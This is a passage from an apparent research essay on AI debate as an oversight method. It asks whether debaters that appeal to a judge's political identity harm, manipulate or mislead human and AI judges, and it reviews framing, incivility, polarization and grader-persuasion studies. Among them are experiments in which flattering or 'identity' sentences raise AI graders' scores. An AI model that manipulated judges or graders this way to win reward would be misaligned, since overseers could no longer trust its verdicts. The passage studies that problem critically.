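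The best reply accepts that judges may be harmed but disputes how much the harm matters. Suppose a developer employs 500 judges, each ends up three degrees colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and a million people then use the trained model. If the model could only become honest in this way, many people would accept that harm, especially if the judges had volunteered and could leave at any time. Jurors sit through upsetting evidence for a similar reason.

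Even if the judge accepts the risk to herself, she can't accept it for her neighbours. If the debates are public, a small effect on each of two million readers could also add up to far more hostility than a large effect on 500 judges. And if plain debates produce equally accurate verdicts, appeals to identity cause this harm without improving accuracy.

Preventing harm to judges may still make debates less accurate. A filter that deleted every mention of conservatives would also delete useful evidence, such as the survey of conservative parents. So harm to judges is a reason to remove identity appeals when little useful evidence would be lost, but it doesn't justify making debates much less accurate.

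This argument doesn't depend on verdicts going wrong, so verdict data can't refute it. Data about the judges could refute it by showing that identity appeals do no harm, meaning that judges and the people they influence end up with the same feelings, trust and attitudes as after a plain debate.

### Appeals that bypass a person's reasons

An identity appeal might be wrong even if it has no effect. Suppose both debaters flatter the conservative judge, but she sees through them, reaches the right verdict, and feels no differently about liberals. On one common philosophical account, manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to weigh reasons, and it is wrong because it treats her as a thing to steer instead of trying to convince her. If this account is right, each debater has at least tried to wrong her, even if the effects of their appeals cancel out.

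The preamble to an American model code for lawyers, which Monroe Freedman quotes in a work on legal ethics, bases the rule of law on respect for each person's dignity and "capacity through reason for enlightened self-government". That ideal supports taking people's reasoning seriously, although it doesn't define manipulation.

Whether an identity appeal fits the account depends on the question and on what the judge already believes:

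- **"You know where our people stand,"** about whether the rule raised the vaccination rate. This fits, because the sentence can only persuade her by distracting her from the evidence.
- **"No conservative believes a mandate does what families do for themselves,"** on the same question. This also fits, because it threatens her place in the group. Fear of losing friends may be a reason to keep quiet about a conclusion, but it isn't a reason to think the conclusion is false.
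- **"Our church has always taught that parents answer for their children's health,"** about whether schools should require vaccination. This doesn't fit if the judge regards her church as a moral authority, since she might well give the same reason herself.

So not every identity appeal is manipulative. The sentence about the church could still manipulate a different judge, such as one who left the church years ago but feels guilty about it. A rough test is to explain to the judge how the sentence is supposed to persuade her, and ask whether she still counts it as a reason.

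The account also covers tricks unrelated to identity, such as burying a weak argument in a very long answer. But it shouldn't cover everything that stirs emotion. A photograph of a child with measles may be upsetting, but it can help the judge understand what is at stake. The argument is therefore against manipulation in general, and it applies to identity appeals only when they manipulate the judge.

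A developer who rewards debaters for winning, knowing that flattery wins, has chosen flattery as the method even without writing it. The objection that software can't wrong anyone because it has no intentions of its own therefore does little to excuse the developer.

A better reply is that a judge can consent to being misled. A conjuror does his audience no wrong because they expect him to mislead them, and a judge might likewise agree to take part after a warning that both debaters will say whatever it takes to win. Such consent probably excuses a good deal. But the conjuror leaves his audience's beliefs about the world unchanged, while a judge may leave with a lower opinion of liberals and no idea that the debate caused it. Her consent excuses less if she could not have known what she was agreeing to.

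Neither verdict data nor evidence that judges leave in the same state they arrived in can refute this argument. Researchers could test how the appeals work more directly by showing judges the sentences that moved them, explaining the technique and asking whether they would still give those sentences the same weight. If most said they would, it would be hard to argue that the appeals had manipulated them.

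## Whether opposing identity appeals leave verdicts accurate

Someone who cares only about accurate verdicts can accept identity appeals if the two sides' appeals offset each other. Political scientists have tested something similar by measuring people's opinions after both sides of a political argument frame the issue to suit themselves.

### Competing frames

A frame presents an issue in a way that draws attention to one consideration over others. Someone who wants to limit building around a city can talk about protecting open space, while an opponent talks about the cost of housing. Neither has to dispute the other's facts. In many early experiments, participants saw only one side's frame, and their opinions usually moved towards it.

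Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, gave people frames from both sides of two issues, urban growth management and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The participants, a mix of adults and college students, gave their opinions on these issues. Each side of each issue had one strong and one weak frame, and different participants read different combinations. A frame counted as strong if people in an earlier test had found it persuasive, whether or not it was a good argument.

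When people read two strong opposing frames, the frames largely cancelled out, and opinions ended up close to those of people who had read no frame. When one frame was strong and the other weak, opinions moved towards the strong side, and the weak frame sometimes backfired by pushing people further that way. A frame's strength mattered more than repetition.

If identity appeals work in the same way, they offset each other only when they are equally strong for the particular judge, and equal skill between the debaters can't guarantee this. Suppose conservatives in the school district have spent a year campaigning against the vaccination requirement. Even if both debaters make their best appeal, a conservative judge will probably find "No conservative believes a mandate does what families do for themselves" more convincing than a claim that conservatives welcomed the rule. For a liberal judge,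 the other debater might have the stronger appeal.

Frames also differ from identity appeals because they can give the judge a relevant reason. Open space is a real reason to limit building, but conservatives' views are not evidence about a vaccination rate. A judge who notices that identity appeals are irrelevant may discount both sides' appeals, and then it wouldn't matter whether they were equally strong.

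Even if opposing frames cancel perfectly, people only return to the opinion they would have held without them, which may be wrong. If 40% of judges would have chosen the right answer after a plain debate, two appeals that cancel out leave the figure at 40%. Chong and Druckman could not have measured accuracy, because there is no established correct answer to how fast a city should grow.

The effect of competing messages also depends on when they arrive. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments in which the messages arrived either together or days or weeks apart. The first, according to The Journalist's Resource, asked 1,302 people about the Patriot Act, the American counter-terrorism law of 2001. Messages that arrived together tended to cancel each other out. When they arrived apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the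 earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message kept the opinion they had formed.

For a judge with strong party loyalties, an opposing identity appeal may come much too late to offset the first, even though she reads both within minutes, which should help them offset each other. She has been hearing from her party for years, so a debater who invokes those loyalties reminds her of a position she already holds. Chong and Druckman found in *Counter-Framing Effects* that people who are motivated to form strong opinions when they first meet a frame tend to defend those opinions against later counter-frames.

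### How an average can hide a leaning

When the appeals are unequal, the judge leans towards one side. Even a strong lean can have a surprisingly small effect on her overall accuracy.

Suppose a judge decides many debates, each between an answer that suits her party and one that doesn't, and each kind of answer is correct half the time. When she leans toward neither, she is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates two causes of error. She may find it hard to tell strong evidence from weak, or she may demand less evidence for one answer than for the other.

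To see the difference, we can score each debate by the impression it makes on her, with positive scores favoring her party's answer and negative scores favoring the other. When her party's answer is true, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of +0.525 and a standard deviation of 1. When it is false, the average is −0.525 and the standard deviation is the same. The distance between the two averages, 1.05, is called her sensitivity, and it measures how well she can tell whether her party's answer is true.

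She also needs a cut-off, called the criterion, above which she picks her party's answer. A judge with no leaning sets it at zero. Now suppose she acquires a strong leaning and the criterion drops to −0.455, so that she picks her party's answer even when the debate points slightly against it. Her sensitivity stays the same. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, her accuracy becomes:

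- Φ(0.525 + 0.455) = Φ(0.98), or about 84%, when the truth favours her party
- Φ(0.525 − 0.455) = Φ(0.07), or about 53%, when it favours the other side

| | No leaning | Strong leaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy when the truth favours her party** | 70% | 84% |
| **Accuracy when the truth favours the other side** | 70% | 53% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 70% | 68% |
| **Gap between the two kinds of question** | 0 points | 31 points |

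The judge's overall accuracy has dropped by two points, which a researcher with a few hundred verdicts could easily mistake for random variation. But on questions where the correct answer is embarrassing for her party, she now does little better than guessing.

The overall figure also depends on the choice of questions. If the truth favoured her party on 80% of them, the same leaning would raise her accuracy to about 77%, and she would look like a better judge than someone with no leaning. If the truth favoured her party on only 20%, her accuracy would fall to about 59%.

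Opposing appeals shift the criterion in opposite directions. If the shifts are equal, the criterion stays at zero and she keeps her 70%. But suppose one appeal shifts it by 0.655 towards her party's answer and the other shifts it back by 0.2. The net shift of 0.455 gives her the strong leaning in the table, even though both debaters appealed to her identity.

Even if equal appeals fully offset each other's effect on the judge's leaning, they could still make her less accurate by leaving less room for evidence. If each debater has 100 words per turn and uses 30 of them to appeal to her loyalties, only 70 are left for evidence. If that lowered her sensitivity from 1.05 to 0.8, her accuracy would fall to about 66% on both kinds of question.

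These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how far an identity appeal moves a judge's criterion. But they show that a verdict study needs to separate questions where the true answer suits the judge from questions where it doesn't.

### Debates before judges who already hold a view

Two studies have tested AI debate on people whose beliefs the researchers recorded in advance. Neither study instructed its debaters to appeal to identity, but the two can show whether debate helps people who start out leaning toward one side.

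Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The debaters, both GPT-4o, could cite source documents, and the judges could question them between rounds. The analysis covers 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

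In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as black hole imaging and supersonic aircraft. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether humans have developed supersonic aircraft. The debate then addressed a narrower question, such as what American policy on supersonic passenger flights was in the 1970s. A person with the wrong general belief would tend to favour the wrong answer to the narrower question. Each participant judged only one session, so no debate could influence the next. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in consultancy.

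| Study | Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Correct general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Wrong general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

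The COVID-19 results offer only limited reassurance. The two camps started two points apart, gained equally from debate, and finished two points apart. A person's general view of the pandemic was evidently a poor predictor of how many claims they would get right, perhaps because some true claims suited each camp. Each camp's average also combines claims its members would welcome with claims they would resist, so it could hide the kind of gap in the worked example.

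The 2026 study is more informative here because its two groups differ in whether their prior beliefs match the truth. The gap between them narrowed from 42 points before the debate to 26 afterwards, so debate seems to have reduced the influence of prior beliefs without removing it. People who began with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right. They also had more room to improve, and neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself.

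The debate judges happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy judges and finished nine points higher, but with groups of this size that final lead could be due to chance. The judges' changes of mind are stronger evidence. After a debate, 21% of judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one and only 4% switched the other way. After consultancy, switches were about equally common in both directions.

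Strongly held beliefs are harder to correct. Among judges in the COVID-19 study who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence but only 33% of those with high confidence. People are often confident about beliefs that matter to their group, so the 33% figure is probably the better guide to a debate on a partisan question.

Both studies tested debate under fairly mild conditions. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics because these often lack an agreed answer. The debaters in both studies also didn't know what the human judges believed, so neither result shows what happens when both debaters know a judge's loyalties and appeal to them.

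An opponent who sticks to the evidence may also not be enough to protect verdicts from manipulative rhetoric. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, such rhetoric still shifted verdicts when only one debater used it.

### AI models as judges

An AI judge has no party to defend, but researchers can instruct it to hold a belief or play a person who does.

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges either the correct or the wrong general belief and then showed them the same debates. Some judges moved in opposite directions. In one version, the researchers asked after the debate about a related claim rather than the one debated. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the correct belief improved from 88.9% to 96.5%, while those with the wrong belief fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy only went from 51.8% to 51.0%.

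When the final question was about the debated claim, GPT-5.2 also became less accurate if it held the wrong belief, falling from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the wrong belief instead improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions may explain part of this difference. Judges had to answer from the assigned point of view but also revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons, and a model that stayed wrong may have put more weight on the first instruction.

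Results were also mixed when the researchers gave the models no belief. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models often knew the answer beforehand, so a debate could more easily confuse them than teach them something.

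Rahman and colleagues came closer to a setting where both debaters can tailor their arguments. They gave GPT-4o judges personas based on their human participants, including age, education, political stance and views on COVID-19. Accuracy was 78.5% when both debaters could read the persona and 77.3% when neither could, so letting both sides adapt to the judge did not visibly reduce accuracy.

That is mildly encouraging, but debaters who can adapt to a judge may not appeal to the judge's identity. The personas were also poor substitutes for people. A model told that it is conservative doesn't risk losing friends over its verdict, and in debates, judges with a persona agreed with the human verdicts slightly less often (66.1%) than judges without one (67.9%).

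*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on whether rhetoric can sway an AI judge. The study added short persuasive sentences to wrong solutions to mathematics problems, leaving the mathematics unchanged, and had AI models grade the solutions from 0 to 5. The sentences used seven techniques, including flattery, pity, appeals to authority and "identity". The identity technique told the model that, as a system built to value logic and accuracy, it would naturally agree with the solution. This appealed to the grader's role and didn't invoke any party or moral community, so it tests something closer to professional pride.

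In detailed results for four graders on six sets of problems, the identity sentences raised the average score in 20 of 24 cases and lowered it in the other four. The average increase was 2.3% in those 20 cases and about 1.8% across all 24, with much of the latter coming from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four graders. GPT-4o raised its scores in only two of its six cases. A single identity sentence therefore had a small effect, though combining identity with an appeal to the grader's past decisions raised one model's scores by 6% to 11%.

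Hwang and colleagues also ran a pairwise test, which is more like a debate. A model compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, and the researchers added persuasive sentences only to solution A. When those sentences appealed to identity, A's share of wins rose from 36% to 41.5%, B's fell from 41% to 39%, and ties fell from 23% to 19.5%. So the model changed some of its verdicts for a reason unrelated to mathematics, even though it had a rival solution to compare.

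They did not add the sentences to both solutions. Identical compliments would probably give the grader no reason to prefer either solution, and the wins might return to their original level. But the drop in ties suggests that rhetoric may make a judge more willing to declare a winner when the solutions deserve a tie, and adding it to both sides might make this worse.

Simple defences did not work well. Telling the grader to ignore attempts at persuasion did little to weaken the identity technique. Asking it to explain its reasoning tended to increase bias overall, because the persuasive language appeared in the explanation. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist persuasion better, but larger models in this study were not reliably harder to sway.

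### Panels and votes

If one judge leans toward one side, a developer could use several and combine their verdicts. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three human judges who had read the same debate, then combined the verdicts the judges had reached alone. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With weighted voting, which counts more confident judges' votes more heavily, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study.

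Voting usefully improves accuracy, but by much less than the gains of almost 20 points suggest. In the three experiments that supplied the judges, individual accuracy rose from about 48% before the debate to 59% after it. Majority voting magnifies a group's errors as well as its successes, so the majority was less accurate than a single judge before the debate and about four points more accurate after it. The weighted vote was about seven points more accurate than a single judge after the debate.

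Weighted voting also works only if confident judges are more often right, as they were in this study. Accuracy across the debate and human discussion groups was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. But an appeal to identity could make judges more confident without making them more accurate, and their votes would then count too much. Consultancy had this kind of effect, raising average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy stayed about the same.

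Voting does little to correct a leaning that most of a group shares. With weighted voting, groups in which most members held the correct general belief reached 86.1% accuracy, while groups in which most held the wrong one reached 44.4%. This 42-point gap is wider than the 26-point gap between individual judges in the single-judge debate condition.

If three judges share the party and leaning of the judge in the worked example and decide independently, their majority is right about 93% of the time when the truth favours their party, but only 54% of the time when it doesn't. Replacing one of them with a judge from the other party who leans equally far the other way changes these figures to 84% and 70%. The gap falls from 39 points to 15, and overall accuracy rises from about 74% to 77%. The benefit would probably be smaller with real judges, whose errors are not independent.

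Discussion among judges didn't make human groups more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after, though their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among AI judges, discussion encouraged conformity. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models and personas reversed this pattern, with lone judges giving up a right answer 19% of the time and correcting a wrong one 26% of the time. Because these panels varied both models and personas, it isn't clear which helped.

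A mixed panel may have a further advantage against identity appeals, though nobody has tested it. If every judge reads the same transcript, a debater who flatters conservatives at the expense of liberals risks losing liberal votes, so plain evidence is safer for both sides. Debaters no longer face that risk if they can write a separate version for each judge, because they could then tell each one that only people like her see the truth.

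## Whether a balanced debate can still change feelings, trust and attitudes

Two appeals that cancel out in a judge's verdict, as strong opposing frames largely did in Chong and Druckman's experiments, might still affect her in other ways. The closest evidence comes from television studies. Researchers staged political arguments in which both speakers behaved equally badly, so that neither gained an advantage, and then measured how viewers felt about politics.

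### Two candidates with one script

For *The New Videomalaise*, Mutz and Reeves (2005) hired actors to play two candidates for Congress, Bob Lindzey and Neil Scott, on a mock talk show. The actors recorded every discussion twice, reading from teleprompters so that their positions and arguments stayed the same. In the civil version, both candidates waited their turn and thanked each other for raising a point. In the uncivil version, both raised their voices, interrupted, rolled their eyes and made remarks such as "You're really missing the point here Neil".

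In the first experiment, 67 people, three quarters of them students, each watched 20 minutes of one version alone. They then answered questions about their trust in politicians, Congress and the American system of government. People who saw the uncivil version trusted all three less. The version they saw explained about 14% of the variation in trust in politicians, 8% for Congress and 5% for the system. Trust in Congress was lower even though neither candidate had ever served there.

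The second experiment covered different issues and had 155 participants, more than half of them from the local community. It added a control group that watched a video about basketball free throws. The trust index combines all the trust questions, and zero is roughly the average across all participants.

| Programme | People | Trust index |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncivil version** | 58 | −0.25 |
| **Basketball video (control)** | 35 | 0.08 |
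| **Civil version** | 62 | 0.19 |

Watching two politicians disagree rudely significantly reduced trust compared with the control group, while watching them disagree politely had no significant effect.

For AI debate, the uncivil version should be compared with a plain debate, but neither the civil version nor the basketball video is quite that. The civil candidates were elaborately courteous, so the difference of 0.44 between the civil and uncivil versions may overstate what rudeness adds to an ordinary exchange. The control group watched the basketball video, so the difference of 0.33 from that group compares an uncivil debate with no debate at all.

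Viewers found the two versions equally informative but the uncivil one more entertaining. Their combined ratings of the two candidates did not differ consistently between versions. In the first experiment, one candidate scored higher in the civil version and the other scored about the same. In the second, the ratings were no higher after the civil version. The viewers' distrust therefore extended to politicians and institutions in general, without a matching drop in their opinion of the two men who had been rude. Similarly, a judge might rate two AI debaters as highly as ever and still lose trust in something she associates with them, such as AI systems, the company that runs the debates or the party whose name they invoke.

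The experiments show that equal rudeness can lower trust without making an argument seem less informative. They can't show that verdicts would have stayed accurate, because the viewers never had to decide who was right and the questions had no answer key. A viewer can find a programme informative and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Mutz and Reeves think people react to rudeness on a screen much as they would to a quarrel in the same room. In the first experiment, people who dislike arguments in everyday life lost the most trust, while those who enjoy them trusted politics slightly more after the uncivil version. Viewers of the civil and uncivil versions thought equally well of open political debate, so they seem to have objected to the candidates' manners rather than the disagreement.

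A third experiment used electrodes on the hands of 16 people to measure skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, while each person watched two civil and two uncivil discussions. Arousal was higher during the uncivil ones. Comparing each person's responses to both kinds of discussion makes such a small sample more useful, but arousal can reflect interest as well as irritation.

The effect on trust didn't last. Interviewers telephoned participants from the second experiment about a month later and found no significant differences between the groups. The uncivil group's trust had returned to the control group's original level. Mutz and Reeves had expected this, because a month of ordinary political news should outweigh one short programme. They suggest that people who constantly see such arguments may have permanently low trust, but they did not test repeated viewing. A judge who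 reads debates for a living would be more like a constant viewer than a participant who watched for 20 minutes.

### Respect for the other side's reasons

Losing trust in politics is different from losing respect for opponents. Mutz (2007), in *Effects of "In-Your-Face" Television Discourse on Perceptions of a Legitimate Opposition*, ran experiments on whether viewers think their opponents have understandable reasons for their views. She found that television can make viewers more aware of those reasons, but that incivility and close-up camera shots, both common in political television, made opposing views seem less legitimate. According to Penn Today's *University of Pennsylvania Professor Measures 'In Your Face' Television Debates' Effect*, the debates also provoked emotional reactions in viewers.

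A judge in an AI debate can become more aware of the other side's arguments without seeing them as more legitimate. After reading about the vaccination requirement, a conservative judge might be able to repeat the liberals' best argument for it and still be more convinced than before that no decent person could accept it. Neither a test of what she had learned nor her verdict would show this change.

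Identity appeals may reduce the other side's perceived legitimacy more directly than bad manners do. A candidate who rolls his eyes only implies that his opponent's view is worthless, whereas a debater who says "Leave the denial to the conservatives" tells a liberal judge that conservatives aren't reasoning at all. But Mutz did not test identity appeals. Written debates also have no close-ups, so only her result on incivility is relevant here.

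### Rudeness in print

AI debates are usually in text, and rudeness may have less effect in writing. Mutz and Reeves expected that even an exact transcript of their programme would seem less uncivil than the recording, because readers wouldn't see one candidate sneering or the other shaking his head. They cite a study by the political scientist Carolyn Funk in which the effects of written accounts of incivility in Congress were in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

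A much larger experiment shows that written insults can change people's feelings about political parties. Druckman, Gubitz and colleagues (2017), in *How Incivility on Partisan Media (De-)Polarizes the Electorate*, surveyed 5,031 Americans. Each person read one text about plans to revive two oil pipelines, presented as the words of a host on either Fox News, which leans Republican, or MSNBC, which leans Democratic. The Fox text supported the pipelines on economic grounds, and the MSNBC text opposed them on environmental grounds. Each text had a respectful version and an uncivil one, which used words such as "idiotic" and "despicable" and showed the host looking outraged. In an earlier test, readers saw no difference in political slant between the respectful and uncivil versions.

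The effect of the insults depended on whose side the host was on. Compared with people who read the civil version from the same outlet:

- **People insulted by proxy on the other side's channel** liked their own party more and the other party less.
- **People who read insults from their own side's channel** liked and trusted their own party less, liked the other party more, and were less likely to take their party's position on the pipelines.

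Druckman and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They argue that most people dislike bad manners and hold them against the party they associate with the speaker. The effects tended to be larger among people who avoid conflict, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. Even people who enjoy conflict reacted to the insults.

This result casts some doubt on the conjecture that two debaters' digs at liberals would add up to more hostility. In the vaccination case, both debaters speak to the conservative judge as fellow conservatives. If she accepts them as conservatives and finds their digs offensive, she might come to like conservatives less and liberals more. Two such appeals could then leave her less polarized than one.

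But she may not find the digs offensive. The uncivil texts were deliberately extreme, while many conservatives wouldn't mind a remark about liberals who "make speeches." If people turn against their own side only when they notice its rudeness, a gentle dig could polarize them more than a gross insult. She may also not see the debaters as part of her side. A television host is a known member of his political camp, but a program that says "our people" might strike her as an impostor.

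The prediction changes if one debater speaks as a conservative and the other as a liberal. If both are rude, the conservative's rudeness should push the judge away from her own party, and the liberal's should push her towards it. The effects on her feelings about the parties might then cancel out, as might the effects on her verdict, but her trust in politics might still fall, as it did among the television viewers. Each survey participant read only one text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone reads both.

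Both studies also concern incivility, which is different from an identity appeal. A debater can be rude without mentioning anyone's group, as in "You're really missing the point," or can invoke a group politely, as in "Our church has always taught that parents answer for their children's health." The television experiments may therefore be a better guide to a debate like the one in Kenton and colleagues' study, in which the solver attacked the critic in capitals and bold type, than to one with courteous appeals to loyalty. A courteous appeal gives the judge no rudeness to react to, and its effect on her could be smaller, larger or different in kind.

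### Does mixed evidence make attitudes more extreme?

A debate might also polarize a judge without any rudeness, because it gives her evidence for both sides. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, tested this on 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed capital punishment. They all read about two supposed studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and reported becoming more certain of their original views.

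Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, help explain the difference in standards. In two experiments, people spent longer examining arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. A judge who does this in an AI debate could read both debaters carefully and still hold one to a much stricter standard.

If mixed evidence regularly made people more extreme, even a plain debate would be risky. Later research suggests that it rarely does. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found that people judged essays by whether they agreed with them. They also found polarization on capital punishment, generally strongest among people with extreme views, but they found it in participants' own reports of how their views had changed. Someone who says "this made me more opposed" may be irritated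 by the evidence but still hold the same opinion as before. Asking people the same question before and after they see the evidence is a safer way to measure change.

*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, published in 1996, separates two changes that both look like polarization: a person with a moderate view becomes more extreme, or a person with no particular view forms a moderate one. The study found that mixed evidence occasionally makes moderate people extreme. A judge who arrives with no opinion about school requirements and leaves mildly in favour of them has undergone only the second kind of change.

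*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) tested whether evidence against a person's view strengthens it, an effect called backlash. Three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, found no evidence of it. The capital punishment experiment closely followed the 1979 procedure but varied the mix of evidence. Each participant read two reports, each of which found that the death penalty deters crime, found that it doesn't, or reached neither conclusion. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading.

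Guess and Coppock's appendix breaks down the results by ideology. The table gives the estimated effect of one report on belief that the death penalty reduces crime, on a seven-point scale.

| Readers | Report that it deters crime | Report that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Liberals** | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| **Moderates** | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| **Conservatives** | +0.11 | −0.50 |

Every group moved in the direction of the evidence. Conservatives, who supported the death penalty more than liberals did, moved furthest when they read evidence against it. If these estimates are accurate, reading one report on each side would raise liberals' belief by 0.12 and lower conservatives' by 0.39, bringing the two groups about half a point closer. That figure is rough because only 121 conservatives took part and the effect of supportive reports on them was not statistically significant. A later note, *Errata*,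 lists eight corrections to the published article, none of which changes its conclusions.

Attitudes to the death penalty changed less than beliefs about deterrence. A report against deterrence lowered support by 0.26 points among conservatives and 0.07 among liberals, while a report in favour made almost no difference in either group. Similarly, a judge could change her verdict on the vaccination requirement while her attitude stays much the same.

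These results are compatible with the finding that people judge evidence more favorably when it supports their views. A judge might call a study sloppy because she dislikes its conclusion and still become slightly less sure of her own. But the results make it unlikely that contrary evidence alone would usually harden her attitude. The reports in these experiments didn't include claims about what loyal conservatives or liberals should think, so we can't infer much from the lack of backlash about how people respond to evidence that comes with such a message.

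### Political conversations with AI

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that an AI system's behaviour can affect how people feel about human liberals and conservatives, even though the system, unlike television candidates and news hosts, isn't part of the political world that viewers were asked about.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, stated their view and discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured affective polarization with feeling thermometers. Before the conversation, people rated their own party at about 74 degrees and the other at about 27, a gap of 47.

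| Chatbot | Gap compared with own party, agrees | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Own party, disagrees** | 3.1 degrees smaller | Colder towards own party |
| **Other party, agrees** | 5.3 degrees smaller | Warmer towards other party |
| **Other party, disagrees** | 3.0 degrees smaller | Warmer towards other party |

The result for an opposing chatbot that disagreed is doubtful. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position, and they suspect it came partly from their instruction to stay civil. In a comparison the researchers had not planned, the two kinds of chatbot that defied expectations left a gap about 2.7 degrees smaller than the two that behaved as expected. People's positions on the issue barely changed in any condition.

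After at least four weeks, the differences in affective polarization had disappeared, but people who had met a dissenting chatbot from their own party still saw themselves as further from their party on the issue.

The chatbots that defied expectations also lowered trust in AI, so a judge may trust an AI debater only because it said what she expected from someone on her side. High trust in the debaters is therefore poor evidence that a debate did not harm her.

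In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Most argued with a chatbot, and a small group wrote an essay instead. Some participants defended their own view while the chatbot attacked it, and others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it. The researchers measured the gap between how people rated those who shared their view on the issue and those who didn't.

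The gap shrank more when the chatbot opposed the participant's real view, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. People in those conversations also moved further towards the other side. Whether the chatbot looked for common ground or tried to win made no significant difference. People who defended their own view ended up less polarized than they began, even when the AI was adversarial and opened with lines such as "No offense, but...".

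The benefits were weaker when the chatbot defended the participant's real view. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing their own view argued well discouraged people from reconsidering it. This may matter for AI debate, because when a judge has a prior view, one of the debaters nearly always argues for it. The opposing debater may soften her feelings towards the other side, while the debater who agrees with her may partly undo that effect.

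The benefits were not uniform. Among people who defended their own view, those who argued with a chatbot became less supportive of democratic norms than those who wrote an essay. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, and many participants started with the highest possible score, so a fall was easier to detect than a rise. Two weeks later, the gap between people's ratings of allies and opponents had widened again, though the second session used a new issue. The comparison with essay writing also rests on only 58 people, and it doesn't show whether arguing with another person would have the same effect.

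Both experiments show that talking to software can change how people feel about other people. But the participants took part in the argument, while a judge in an AI debate mostly reads and then decides. She might be less affected because nobody is challenging her directly, or more affected because she only has to take in what both debaters write.

### When both debaters behave as expected

Suppose one AI debater speaks as a conservative and defends the answer conservatives would like, while the other speaks as a liberal and defends the liberal answer. A conservative judge then hears an ally who agrees with her and an opponent who disagrees. In the chatbot study, both kinds of conversation matched expectations, and the drop in polarization came from conversations that defied them. There is therefore little reason to expect that drop here.

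There is also no direct evidence that such a debate would increase polarization. The chatbot study had no control group without a conversation, so the agreeable chatbot from the participant's own party may have increased hostility, or it may have had no effect while the others reduced it. Testing this for AI debate would still require a comparison with a pair of debaters who claim no party.

That comparison matters because identity appeals can leave a judge worse off than a plain debate would have, even if she is no worse off than when she arrived. This is a real possibility because Zhu and colleagues found that a vigorous opponent reduced polarization. Suppose a plain debate would narrow the gap between a judge's feelings towards the two parties from 47 degrees to 43, while the same debate with identity appeals would narrow it only to 46. She would leave slightly less polarized than she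 came, but with a gap three degrees wider than after the plain debate.

A developer could apply the chatbot result by swapping the roles, so that the liberal debater defends the answer conservatives like and the conservative debater defends the other. This might reduce polarization, but judging by the chatbot study, it would also reduce trust in AI. The swap would be dishonest if the debaters merely pretended to belong to a party to surprise the judge.

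In the vaccination case, both debaters claim to be conservatives, so the judge hears one ally who agrees with her and another who doesn't. In the chatbot study, disagreement from one's own side narrowed the gap overall, but the effect was significant only among Democrats. Among Republicans, only agreement from the other side had a significant effect. The chatbots were also civil and weren't instructed to sneer at the other party. The digs at liberals in the vaccination debate could easily outweigh whatever the judge gains from hearing a conservative disagree with her.

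The gap can also stay the same while her feelings change. If both debaters annoy her, her rating of conservatives might fall from 74 degrees to 70 and her rating of liberals from 27 to 23. Her affective polarization would still be 47, so the appeals would seem to have offset each other, even though she now feels colder towards both groups.

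## Whether a changed judge decides later cases worse

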